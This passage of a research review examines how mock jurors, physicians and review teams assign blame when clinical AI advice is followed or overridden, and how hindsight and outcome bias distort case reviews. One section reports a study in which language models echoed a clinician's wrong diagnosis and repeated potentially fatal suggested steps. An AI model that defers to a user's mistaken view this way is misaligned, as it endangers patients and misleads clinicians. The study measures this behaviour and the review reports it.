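In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the nonstandard dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the nonstandard one, both among doctors who followed the AI's advice and among those who rejected it. Participants therefore gave almost twice as much weight to the AI's support as to standard care.

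The pattern was the same among US participants in 2023, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points and standard care added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, although the AI's advice mattered only about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the change does not prove this, because the two studies recruited participants through different companies, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US respondents for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

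The German physicians were more lenient than either public sample. Their average ratings were above 5 for all four decisions, so as a group they did not consider any unreasonable. They gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the standard dose when the AI recommended it. They rated the doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose as highly as the one who accepted the standard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that participants found accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable. But their test treats two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points for the physicians. The 95% interval for the difference between the physicians' ratings runs from 0.20 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.75 points in favour of accepting it, so physicians might still have a modest preference for accepting it.

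The main implication for a clinic is that people may judge a doctor more harshly for overriding a tool than for following its bad advice, which could discourage doctors from overriding it even when they have good reasons. The experiments can't show how strong this effect would be in a case discussion. Participants could blame only the doctor, since nobody asked them about the vendor or the hospital. Tobia and colleagues also describe the rejected advice as correct, which a real team could not know.

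### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the case of a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
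|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | One third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly three quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Judging the radiologist more harshly when the AI found the bleed can still be rational, because the AI's success is some evidence that the bleed was visible. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the AI detects different kinds of bleeds.

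Suppose an AI detects 95% of obvious bleeds and 60% of subtle ones, and that the bleeds radiologists miss are equally likely to be obvious or subtle. If the AI finds a bleed that the radiologist missed, the chance that it was obvious rises from 50% to 61%. If the AI misses it too, that chance falls to 11%. With these invented figures, the AI's failure should excuse the radiologist much more than its success should condemn them. Bernstein's participants instead gave more weight to the AI's success, which raised the share siding against the radiologist by about 18 percentage points compared with the version without AI, while its failure lowered that share by only about 6.

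Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes. If the error rate participants heard was low, they may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, examined whether the radiologist's behaviour also matters. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

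The second reading did not find the bleed, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for taking care. A case discussion should give this credit too. But this experiment does not show whether second readings help radiologists find more bleeds, and a hospital could introduce them mainly to protect its staff from lawsuits.

### Blame for the hospital

Patients may also blame the hospital that chose the AI. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two studies with 299 and 602 participants. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, the researchers define an adverse event as an unintended injury caused by medical management rather than the patient's disease. For example, an AI system could misread a scan and delay the right treatment.

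According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a vignette experiment on AI in facial surgery, experiments show that institutions attract greater blame after adverse events involving AI. This can be reasonable, since a hospital decides which software to buy and how staff should use it. The prospect of blame also gives the hospital a reason to conclude in its own review that a clinician made a mistake, especially if managers expect the findings to become public. The experiments measure how the public reacts to a hospital, so they cannot show whether review teams shift blame to clinicians.

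### Whom clinicians hold responsible

*From Assistance to Autonomy* also summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often named developers and institutions. The physicians' answers could reflect self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on other people or circumstances. But physicians know more than most patients about who sets up hospital software, so they may have had good reasons for their answers.

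Junior doctors in Sydney were more willing to accept responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% said the clinician alone would be responsible for an adverse event involving the use of AI, and another 48% said the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. Nobody held the developer solely responsible. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 29 people, and it is easier to accept responsibility when the event is hypothetical.

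Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Others worried about what would happen if they disagreed with the AI.

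Researchers could test directly for self-serving attribution by asking clinicians how much the AI and their own judgement contributed to good and bad results in their own cases, then asking colleagues who had not treated the patients to answer the same question from the same files. It would be evidence of self-serving attribution if the treating clinicians gave themselves more credit for successes, and the AI more blame for failures, than their colleagues did. None of the studies described here made that comparison. The German physicians in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment judged a fictional doctor, so they had no mistake of their own to defend.

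### The nearest human, or the software

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

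van Voorst (2024), in *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, found a similar concern in roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses, and 35 ethicists and software engineers. Hospitals expect clinicians to catch an algorithm's errors, although most clinicians have no training in how it works. She warns that responsibility could therefore shift from the people who design and buy the technology to the people who use it. One participant, a professor of ethical AI, asked why doctors should answer for an algorithm's mistakes if weather forecasters don't.

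Training does not necessarily solve the problem. A cardiology professor told van Voorst that staff attended courses to tick a box while thinking about the next patient. Van Voorst argues that younger doctors may also find it harder to challenge an AI if learning about software leaves them less time to develop clinical intuition. Her article is a commentary and does not count how many participants held each view, so it explains these concerns but gives little indication of how common they are.

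Some respondents to a survey in Wales, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, feared that clinicians would blame AI for their own mistakes and that the government would use it as an excuse for its failures. They also worried that clinicians might reject AI recommendations without good reason.

The mock-juror experiments partly support both concerns. Bernstein's participants were harsh on a radiologist who missed what the AI had found, and only slightly more forgiving when the AI had missed it too, which fits Elish's argument fairly well. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, though, following harmful AI advice made the doctor look more reasonable, so the AI's involvement protected the doctor. Neither experiment properly tests Elish's argument, because participants could not choose between blaming the doctor and blaming the developer.

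*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Doctors may face claims for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Sokol recommends that they record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it.

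### What an anthropologist saw in hospitals

For *Redefining intelligence*, van Voorst interviewed and observed clinicians at two hospitals in the Netherlands and two in Estonia. In the Netherlands, she sat with a dermatologist who used an algorithm to assess photographs of moles. The algorithm rarely missed skin cancer but often raised false alarms. Its designers had told her that its colours and round numbers gave doctors clear guidance. The dermatologist instead took a very high number as a reason to investigate. When one case came up red, he enlarged the photograph and said he wanted to see the patient in person, though he could not explain exactly why.

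Other doctors also found it hard to say when they would disregard the algorithm. One said, "You just know." They talked to the screen and described the software as a colleague. A cardiologist said that she and her "digital colleague" negotiated until they reached a decision. Van Voorst argues that the doctors and the software adjust to each other until it is hard to say who contributed what. A doctor who calls in a patient because of an alarm and finds nothing wrong may trust the software less next time, and the doctor's feedback helps to improve the software.

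Her examples show the doctors' side of this process much more clearly than the software's. They include no measurements of how an algorithm changed in response to feedback, and software that stays fixed between updates would not adapt in this way. Even so, a team reviewing such a decision a year later would struggle to divide the credit between the doctor and the software. The file might show a high risk score and an appointment, but not whether the photograph would have worried the doctor without the score.

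Van Voorst found much less negotiation at a laboratory in Estonia, where an AI system searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff she interviewed said that a human should always oversee the system, but none of them understood how it had been built or how it reached its predictions. When she asked whether it ever made mistakes, the head of the department answered, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" and said that only humans did.

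Van Voorst could attend only one brief meeting where clinicians and doctoral researchers discussed the system's results. Nobody questioned a calculation or asked what data it was based on. The participants treated the results as starting points for grant applications, new studies and articles. This is the closest her fieldwork comes to a review meeting, but the group was planning research, not comparing advice with patients' outcomes.

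The staff trusted the system partly because nobody had ever caught it making a mistake, which is weak evidence of accuracy if nobody checks. A group with this much trust in an algorithm would also find it hard to review a failure fairly, because it would assume that a person had made the mistake. The staff also seemed to have forgotten that a pharmaceutical company had funded the programmer and wanted an algorithm to detect diseases for which it had or was developing treatments. The results could be accurate and still reflect the company's choice of which diseases to look for. Van Voorst does not claim that the algorithm made errors, and her findings come from a single laboratory.

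### Trust after a visible mistake

A review can also change how willing staff are to use the AI afterwards. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecasts better than the human alternative.

Later research has found that the reaction varies. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites reviews in which people's opinion of an algorithm's advice depended on the task, the stakes, how visible its errors were and how much control a human kept. Aversion was strongest where the consequences were serious, the judgement was subjective or the decision concerned the body. Many medical decisions meet at least one of these conditions.

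Tobia and colleagues think their results may be an exception. The two doctors participants rated most reasonable had both accepted advice that turned out to be wrong for the patient. But participants rated the doctor, not the AI, and the researchers did not ask whether, after reading about the AI's mistake, they would want it to advise on their own treatment. People can think a doctor was reasonable to trust a system without trusting it themselves.

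Clinicians who work with an algorithm every day see many of its errors, and van Voorst describes different responses to them. The Dutch dermatologists knew about the false alarms and checked for them, but still valued the tool. In her commentary, she also mentions physicians who had seen so many false positives that they deliberately ignored the alarms. The dermatologists' response is more useful, because a doctor who ignores every alarm will also miss the correct ones.

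Case discussions could make aversion worse by showing staff mostly failures. Suppose a dosing tool makes 500 suggestions a year, 25 of them unsound, and the clinic's meetings discuss only 12 of the unsound ones. Staff will have heard about 12 failures and no successes, although 95% of the suggestions were sound. No study described here tested whether meetings have this effect. A team that has measured the tool's overall error rate could reduce the risk by stating that rate at the start of the discussion.

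### When the clinician's opinion changes the AI's answer

A clinician can influence an AI's answer before deciding whether to follow it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this using eight language models in 21 configurations and 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first read a case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same case with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis.

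When the expert opinion included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 configurations improved. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain was probably copying, because the answer was already in the prompt.

In another version, the researchers left the correct diagnosis out of the clinician's opinion. The models then listed it an average of 5.4 points less often than they had on their own. The decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The rate fell by almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but hardly changed for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

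The misleading opinions also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Clinicians had rated how much harm each step could cause. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting.

Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped in tests on three models. A reviewer should therefore look at how the clinician worded an opinion as well as its content.

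The researchers wrote the opinions in advance, so the main experiment does not show how often working clinicians mislead an AI. They found similar shifts when they ran GPT-4o on data from an earlier study of clinicians working with AI. The share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model was given the clinician's opinion. Concordance means little in these conditions because the software may be repeating what the clinician told it.

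Suppose a man of 58 with diabetes comes to a clinic with nausea and stomach pain. His glucose is nearly normal. The doctor types the symptoms, test results and medicines into an AI tool and adds, "Probably a stomach bug. Plan to send him home." The tool lists a stomach infection as the most likely cause and does not mention ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that one of his diabetes drugs can cause even when glucose is close to normal. The doctor sends him home, and the next day an ambulance takes him to hospital with ketoacidosis.

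A team that looks only at the tool's answer would conclude that the AI was wrong and the doctor trusted it too much. A team using tool-in-loop attribution would also examine what the doctor typed. The team can rerun the prompt 20 times with the doctor's opinion and 20 times without it. If ketoacidosis appears in 6 of the answers with the opinion and 17 of those without it, the doctor's opinion probably helped cause the omission. The doctor then took the answer as independent support for his own idea.

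That finding does not mean that the doctor deserves most of the blame, because doctors naturally mention what they suspect, and the vendor should have tested how the tool responds when that suspicion is wrong. The clinic could ask doctors to request the tool's list before entering their own opinion. If ketoacidosis appeared in only 2 of 20 answers whether or not the doctor gave an opinion first, that change would not help, and the vendor would need to improve how the tool handles such cases.

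The team can check a success the same way. If the tool had named ketoacidosis only after the doctor suggested it, the doctor would deserve most of the credit for the diagnosis.

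## Experiments on hindsight bias and outcome bias in clinical review

An AI system's advice influences how people judge the doctor who received it. The patient's outcome also influences that judgement, even when nothing else in the file changes. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s. In *Hindsight bias*, Baruch Fischhoff traces his first experiments to the psychologist Paul Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences". The clinical experiments described below tested judgements of ordinary care, so applying their results to AI reviews requires a further inference.

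### Estimates made with and without the result

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. Each student read a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that gave each group a different one of these as the true result, so three of the groups received a false ending.

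Fischhoff tested whether students thought a result more likely if they had read that it happened than if they did not know the ending. They did in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The comparisons used four events, two of them psychotherapy cases. In one comparison, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

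The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after several defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

Raising an estimate after learning that the British won can be reasonable, because the result is evidence about such wars. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third experiment, students who knew an ending guessed what students who did not know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Reviewers face much the same task when they ask what a colleague should have foreseen.

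FORRT's replication page for the work, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people. A 2025 paper on one of the failed attempts concluded that the original was hard to replicate.

Combining many studies gives a better estimate of the size of hindsight bias than a single experiment does. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means that an average person who knows the result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it would. An effect of that size matters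 in a clinic that reviews hundreds of cases, but a small experiment could easily miss it.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists divide hindsight bias into three components. The first is distorted memory, where people recall their earlier prediction as closer to the result than it was. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. Their remembered estimates were higher than the originals for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

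The second component is inevitability, the feeling that events had to turn out as they did. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", and his first experiment found a mild form of it. Only 2.1% of the students who were told an ending said it had been certain, but most thought it more likely than did students who weren't told the ending.

The third is a sense of foreseeability, the belief that a person could have predicted the result at the time. Fischhoff's second and third experiments measured this.

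All three could affect one case discussion. Imagine a patient's kidneys failed a month after a doctor prescribed a new drug. The doctor remembers having worried about the kidneys, although she didn't mention them in her note. A nurse says the drug was bound to cause trouble in such a frail man. A consultant thinks any competent doctor would have expected it. Checking the note can correct the doctor's memory, but it can't show whether the kidney failure was inevitable. The nurse and the consultant may also disagree, since a hidden illness can make an outcome inevitable without making it foreseeable.

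### The same decision with a different ending

Hindsight bias can lower a reviewer's opinion of a decision by making the harm seem more likely than it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether the outcome also affects that opinion directly. They told participants the probabilities, which left no reason to revise them, and varied only the outcome.

In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he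 died.

Across seven pairs of cases, students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it had turned out well. Each student saw both versions of every pair, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this by repeating the experiment online with 692 participants and comparing different people's ratings. They again found outcome bias.

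Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count when rating decisions. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successful decisions higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher. A reviewer's claim to have ignored the outcome is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect on the review.

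Some students might have suspected that the physician operated badly or knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in a later experiment with 29 participants by stating that the physician did not perform the surgery, could not choose who did, and knew nothing that participants had not read. They also excluded ratings from people who thought outcomes should count. The remaining difference was 2.9 points on a 60-point scale, or about 5%, compared with about 12% in the first experiment. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the cases and participants differed, but the smaller one suggests that some of the original effect may have come from reasonable guesses about the physician.

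### When clinicians do the reviewing

In *Hindsight bias among physicians weighing the likelihood of diagnoses*, Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues (1981) gave 75 practising physicians the same case history. One group estimated the probability of four possible diagnoses. The researchers told each of the other four groups that a different one was correct and asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing this. When the supposedly correct diagnosis was one of the less likely ones, physicians who had been told it was correct gave it a far higher probability than those who had not.

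Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) came closest to testing hindsight bias at a real meeting, in *Hindsight bias: an impediment to accurate probability estimation in clinicopathologic conferences*. At these conferences, a doctor reasons aloud through a difficult case before the correct diagnosis is announced. Some of the physicians present estimated the probabilities of several diagnoses before the announcement, and others afterwards. Less experienced physicians showed hindsight bias, while more experienced physicians showed it on the easier cases but not on the hardest ones. The physicians gave individual estimates, so the study did not show whether talking to colleagues would have increased or reduced the bias.

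Other experiments asked clinicians to grade care instead of estimating probabilities. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when it was made temporary. Every patient had been harmed, so a difference in the severity of the harm was enough to change the ratings.

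Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality in retrospective case note review*, asked 93 clinicians to score three cases for a fictional governance meeting. Each case ended either with a full recovery or with the patient's death shortly after leaving hospital. For a patient with a swollen leg, clinicians scored the care as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, they scored it as adequate after recovery and poor after death. The outcome swayed senior clinicians as much as junior ones. The experiment mostly measured what this report calls outcome bias, despite the paper's title, because participants graded the care and did not estimate its risks.

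*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, points out that the study was small and its recruitment method unclear. It also notes that every case received the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. A different reviewer might therefore have graded the same patient's file differently, even without outcome bias.

### A failing grade with careful feedback

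Senior doctors regularly give general practitioners in training feedback on their reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 Dutch supervisors six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering another plausible one. For example, a trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia and does not consider a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers on antibiotics, and in the other the patient has a clot and gets worse.

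Supervisors gave the trainee's reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient was harmed. Because 6 is the Dutch pass mark, the average score was a pass or a fail depending on the outcome. They also made more criticisms after harm, an average of 2.35 per case compared with 1.80 after recovery.

Yet 97% of their comments were about the diagnostic process, not the result. A reader of the feedback would find sensible points about the trainee's reasoning and little sign that the outcome had affected the grade. Minutes that record only discussion of reasoning therefore don't prove that a meeting avoided outcome bias. Scoring the trainee again after writing the feedback made no significant difference.

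Reviewers also find more faults when they know that a diagnosis was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 physicians read eight cases and chose from a list the cognitive biases they thought each doctor had shown. They found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an incorrect one. The participants belonged to a society dedicated to improving diagnosis, so they probably knew more about cognitive bias than most doctors. Even so, their agreement on whether a particular bias was present was at most 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

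If reviewers mention automation bias only after a patient is harmed, they may be inferring it from the outcome rather than from what the doctor did.

Doctors may also judge their own decisions by the result. Mazzocco, Rumiati and Cherubini cite earlier work by Sacchi and Cherubini that found this effect. In a case discussion, the treating doctor could therefore be harder on herself than her decision deserves, or too satisfied with a risky choice that happened to work.

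### An experiment that left out the ending

Most of these studies compare a good ending with a bad one, so they can't show whether harm lowers the rating or recovery raises it. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included a group that read the cases without an ending. The participants were 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. The researchers chose four cases with care ranging from excellent to poor. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate for three of these cases.

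| Case and quality of care | No ending | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Injury, below-average care | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 8% | 24% | 5% |

A bad outcome cut the rating of good care almost in half, and a good outcome tripled the share of reviewers who found poor care adequate. Good outcomes hardly changed ratings of good care, and bad outcomes hardly changed ratings of poor care, partly because a rating of 84% can't rise much and one of 8% can't fall much further. In practice, reviewers are most likely to condemn good care after harm and to excuse poor care after recovery.

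Plaum and colleagues also measured hindsight bias by asking doctors to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. In the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 14.9% when the case description gave no outcome and 32.4% when it gave a bad one. Doctors who know that a patient was harmed may therefore think both that the risk was higher and that the care was worse. The experiment cannot show how much of the lower rating of care came from the higher risk estimate.

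### Cases where the outcome made little difference

In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and doctors rated it about the same whatever the outcome. Their estimates of the risk stayed between 6.6% and 8.0%. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare. Care that closely follows accepted practice may also leave reviewers little to criticise.

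The symptom does not seem to matter. Banham-Hall and Stevens found an effect in their headache case but not in their chest pain case, while Plaum and colleagues found the opposite. Caplan and colleagues found no significant effect in 6 of their 21 pairs.

The influence of the outcome may also depend on the question reviewers answer. A US survey gave primary care physicians descriptions of malpractice cases and asked whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms affected their answers substantially, but changing the outcome hardly affected them. The outcome may have mattered less because whether to refer a patient is a more specific question than how good the care was, but the survey did not compare the two types of question, so this explanation is a guess.

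### How the bias could act on AI review

None of the experiments described here varied the patient's outcome while clinicians judged AI advice or a colleague's response to it. The chemotherapy experiment with mock jurors and German physicians could not measure outcome bias because the patient came to harm in every version. An overview of AI by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) discusses several mental habits that can weaken a clinician's check of AI output, including automation bias and confirmation bias. It does not discuss hindsight bias or outcome bias because it is about checking output before use.

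A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could write one case with an AI suggestion, vary whether the doctor follows it, and end each version with recovery, harm or no outcome. They could also have doctors discuss the case in groups. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used focus groups in England and Wales, and gave each group one of three versions of a real psychiatric case, ending in suicide, homicide or no incident.

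Until someone runs such a test, we have to infer the likely effects from ordinary care. In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure has swollen ankles, and an AI tool suggests doubling her diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The higher dose should ease her breathing but also makes fainting more likely. Either dose is reasonable given the information available.

| Doctor's response | What happens next | What a biased team might conclude |
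|---|---|---|
| Follows the suggestion | She faints and breaks her wrist | The tool was reckless and the doctor trusted it blindly |
| Follows the suggestion | Her breathing improves | The tool works well |
| Overrides it | She goes to hospital short of breath | The doctor ignored good advice |
| Overrides it | She stays well | The doctor showed sound judgement |

The four conclusions can't all be right, because the tool's suggestion and the information behind it are the same in each row. The bias favours whichever choice happened to precede a good result, whether it was the AI's or the doctor's.

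The same bias can lead reviewers to rate an unsound suggestion too highly, just as the Dutch supervisors on average gave a passing grade to trainees who had overlooked a plausible diagnosis but whose patients recovered.

Hindsight bias could also distort counts of diagnostic errors, even though they look objective. Reviewers usually know how the case ended, whether they are counting a doctor's errors or an AI's. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that this knowledge makes the correct diagnosis seem more probable than it was at the time.

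The ratings for the abdominal pain case give an idea of how large the distortion could be. When doctors weren't told the outcome, 16% rated the care as inadequate, compared with 12% after a good outcome and 56% after a bad one. If reviewers judged an AI's suggestions in the same way and 30% of the patients did badly, they would mark about 25% of the suggestions as inadequate instead of 16%. At a hospital with sicker patients, where 60% did badly, they would mark about 38%. The second hospital might wrongly blame its software for a difference caused by its patients' condition.

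### What a saved AI output adds

A saved output shows exactly what the tool advised and, if it includes a risk estimate, how likely the harm seemed before it happened. This protects the team against distorted memory and, to some extent, against overestimating how foreseeable the harm was. It may not reduce outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants knew the exact probabilities and still rated decisions by their results.

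The same record can make an ignored warning look more obvious than it was. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, the signals that later seemed decisive were mixed with many that pointed elsewhere.

An AI tool can produce the same mixture. Suppose that over a year doctors at a heart clinic decide not to act on 200 warnings that a patient may soon need hospital treatment, and ten of those patients are admitted within a month. When the team discusses one of the ten, it sees a red warning followed by an emergency, but not the 190 warnings that no admission followed. The warning looks decisive in the file, even though only 5% of the warnings the doctors set aside were followed by an admission.

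If a language model lists eight possible diagnoses and the sixth turns out to be correct, a reviewer may say that the AI had found the answer. But when the doctor read the list, there was no sign that the sixth diagnosis deserved more attention than the other seven.

A saved suggestion also gives the team a specific alternative to compare with what the doctor did. In a third experiment, Baron and Hershey tested how learning the outcome of a rejected alternative affects judgement of a decision, using a bet instead of a medical decision. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision at 15.1 if they learned that the bet would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. He received $200 either way, and he could not have known how the bet would turn out.

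Baron and Hershey thought this test could not be run with medical decisions, because the result of the treatment not chosen is usually unknown. A saved AI suggestion does not reveal that result either. But when a doctor overrides the AI and the patient is harmed, colleagues can easily imagine that the AI's treatment would have worked, whereas without a recorded suggestion they would first have to think of an alternative. No experiment described here tested whether the record has this effect, though the results with bets make it plausible.

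The record can also be unfair to the doctor because it preserves the AI's advice word for word but may contain nothing about why she disagreed. In July, she has to explain from memory what worried her in March, to colleagues who already know that the patient was harmed. Her explanation may sound like an excuse even if it is accurate. She may also have unknowingly changed it to fit the outcome.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

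Baron and Hershey think reviewers should give outcomes some weight. They distinguish between information that only the decision maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. Only the judge knows the outcome, but it can still be useful if the judge does not know what the decision maker knew.

If a doctor approved an insulin dose but left no note, dangerously low blood sugar that night is some evidence that she overlooked a risk. The evidence is weak, as the earlier calculation of failure rates shows, but the team may have little else. Baron and Hershey observe that people reasonably set up inquiries into disasters and seldom into policies that turned out well. If a decision maker hides what they knew, the outcome can also be more informative than their account.

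Outcomes are also useful for learning about a series of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Someone who doesn't know how many cards are red can learn from each draw. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck and returns each card learns nothing about the chance of drawing red, because they already know that half the cards are red.

A new AI tool is like the unknown deck, and a tool with a long record is closer to the ordinary deck. If a tool's suggestions have failed once in 20 similar cases, another failure raises its failure rate from 5% to almost 10%. If they have failed 250 times in 5,000 cases, another failure leaves the rate at about 5%. A team can therefore be right to react more strongly to a failure of a new tool than to one of an established tool, if the cases are similar and the team did not pick them because they failed.

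This defence also applies to some of the clinical experiments. An anaesthetist who reads about a permanent injury might reasonably suspect that a colleague made a mistake the summary left out. Part of the 31-point drop that Caplan and colleagues found could reflect that suspicion. This explanation is less convincing for Baron and Hershey's later experiment, where participants knew the physician had no extra information and agreed that outcomes shouldn't count.

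The more complete the record, the less a reviewer can learn about the decision from its outcome. If the team has the prompt, the AI's output, what was on the screen and the doctor's reasons, it can judge the decision from those. If it has only a dose and a date, it should give the outcome some weight. Records are rarely complete, though. A doctor may have noticed that a patient looked unsteady and not written it down, so a later fall would be a reason to ask the doctor what she had noticed.

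A team can separate learning from bias by checking whether the outcome led it to relevant information it had missed. In the heart failure example, suppose the woman faints after the dose increase, and this leads the team to a low blood pressure reading that was in her file on the day of the visit. The reading is a good reason to criticize the suggestion, and would have been just as good a reason if she had not fainted. If the team finds nothing new but still lowers its opinion of the suggestion, that is outcome bias. If it also now thinks that fainting had been likely all along, without any fact to support the higher estimate, that is hindsight bias.

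The team may still decide to handle the next patient differently. If four of the last ten women on the higher dose have fainted, when doctors had expected one in twenty, the tool's advice probably needs to change. That would not make the original decision poor, because the doctor did not have those results when she made it.

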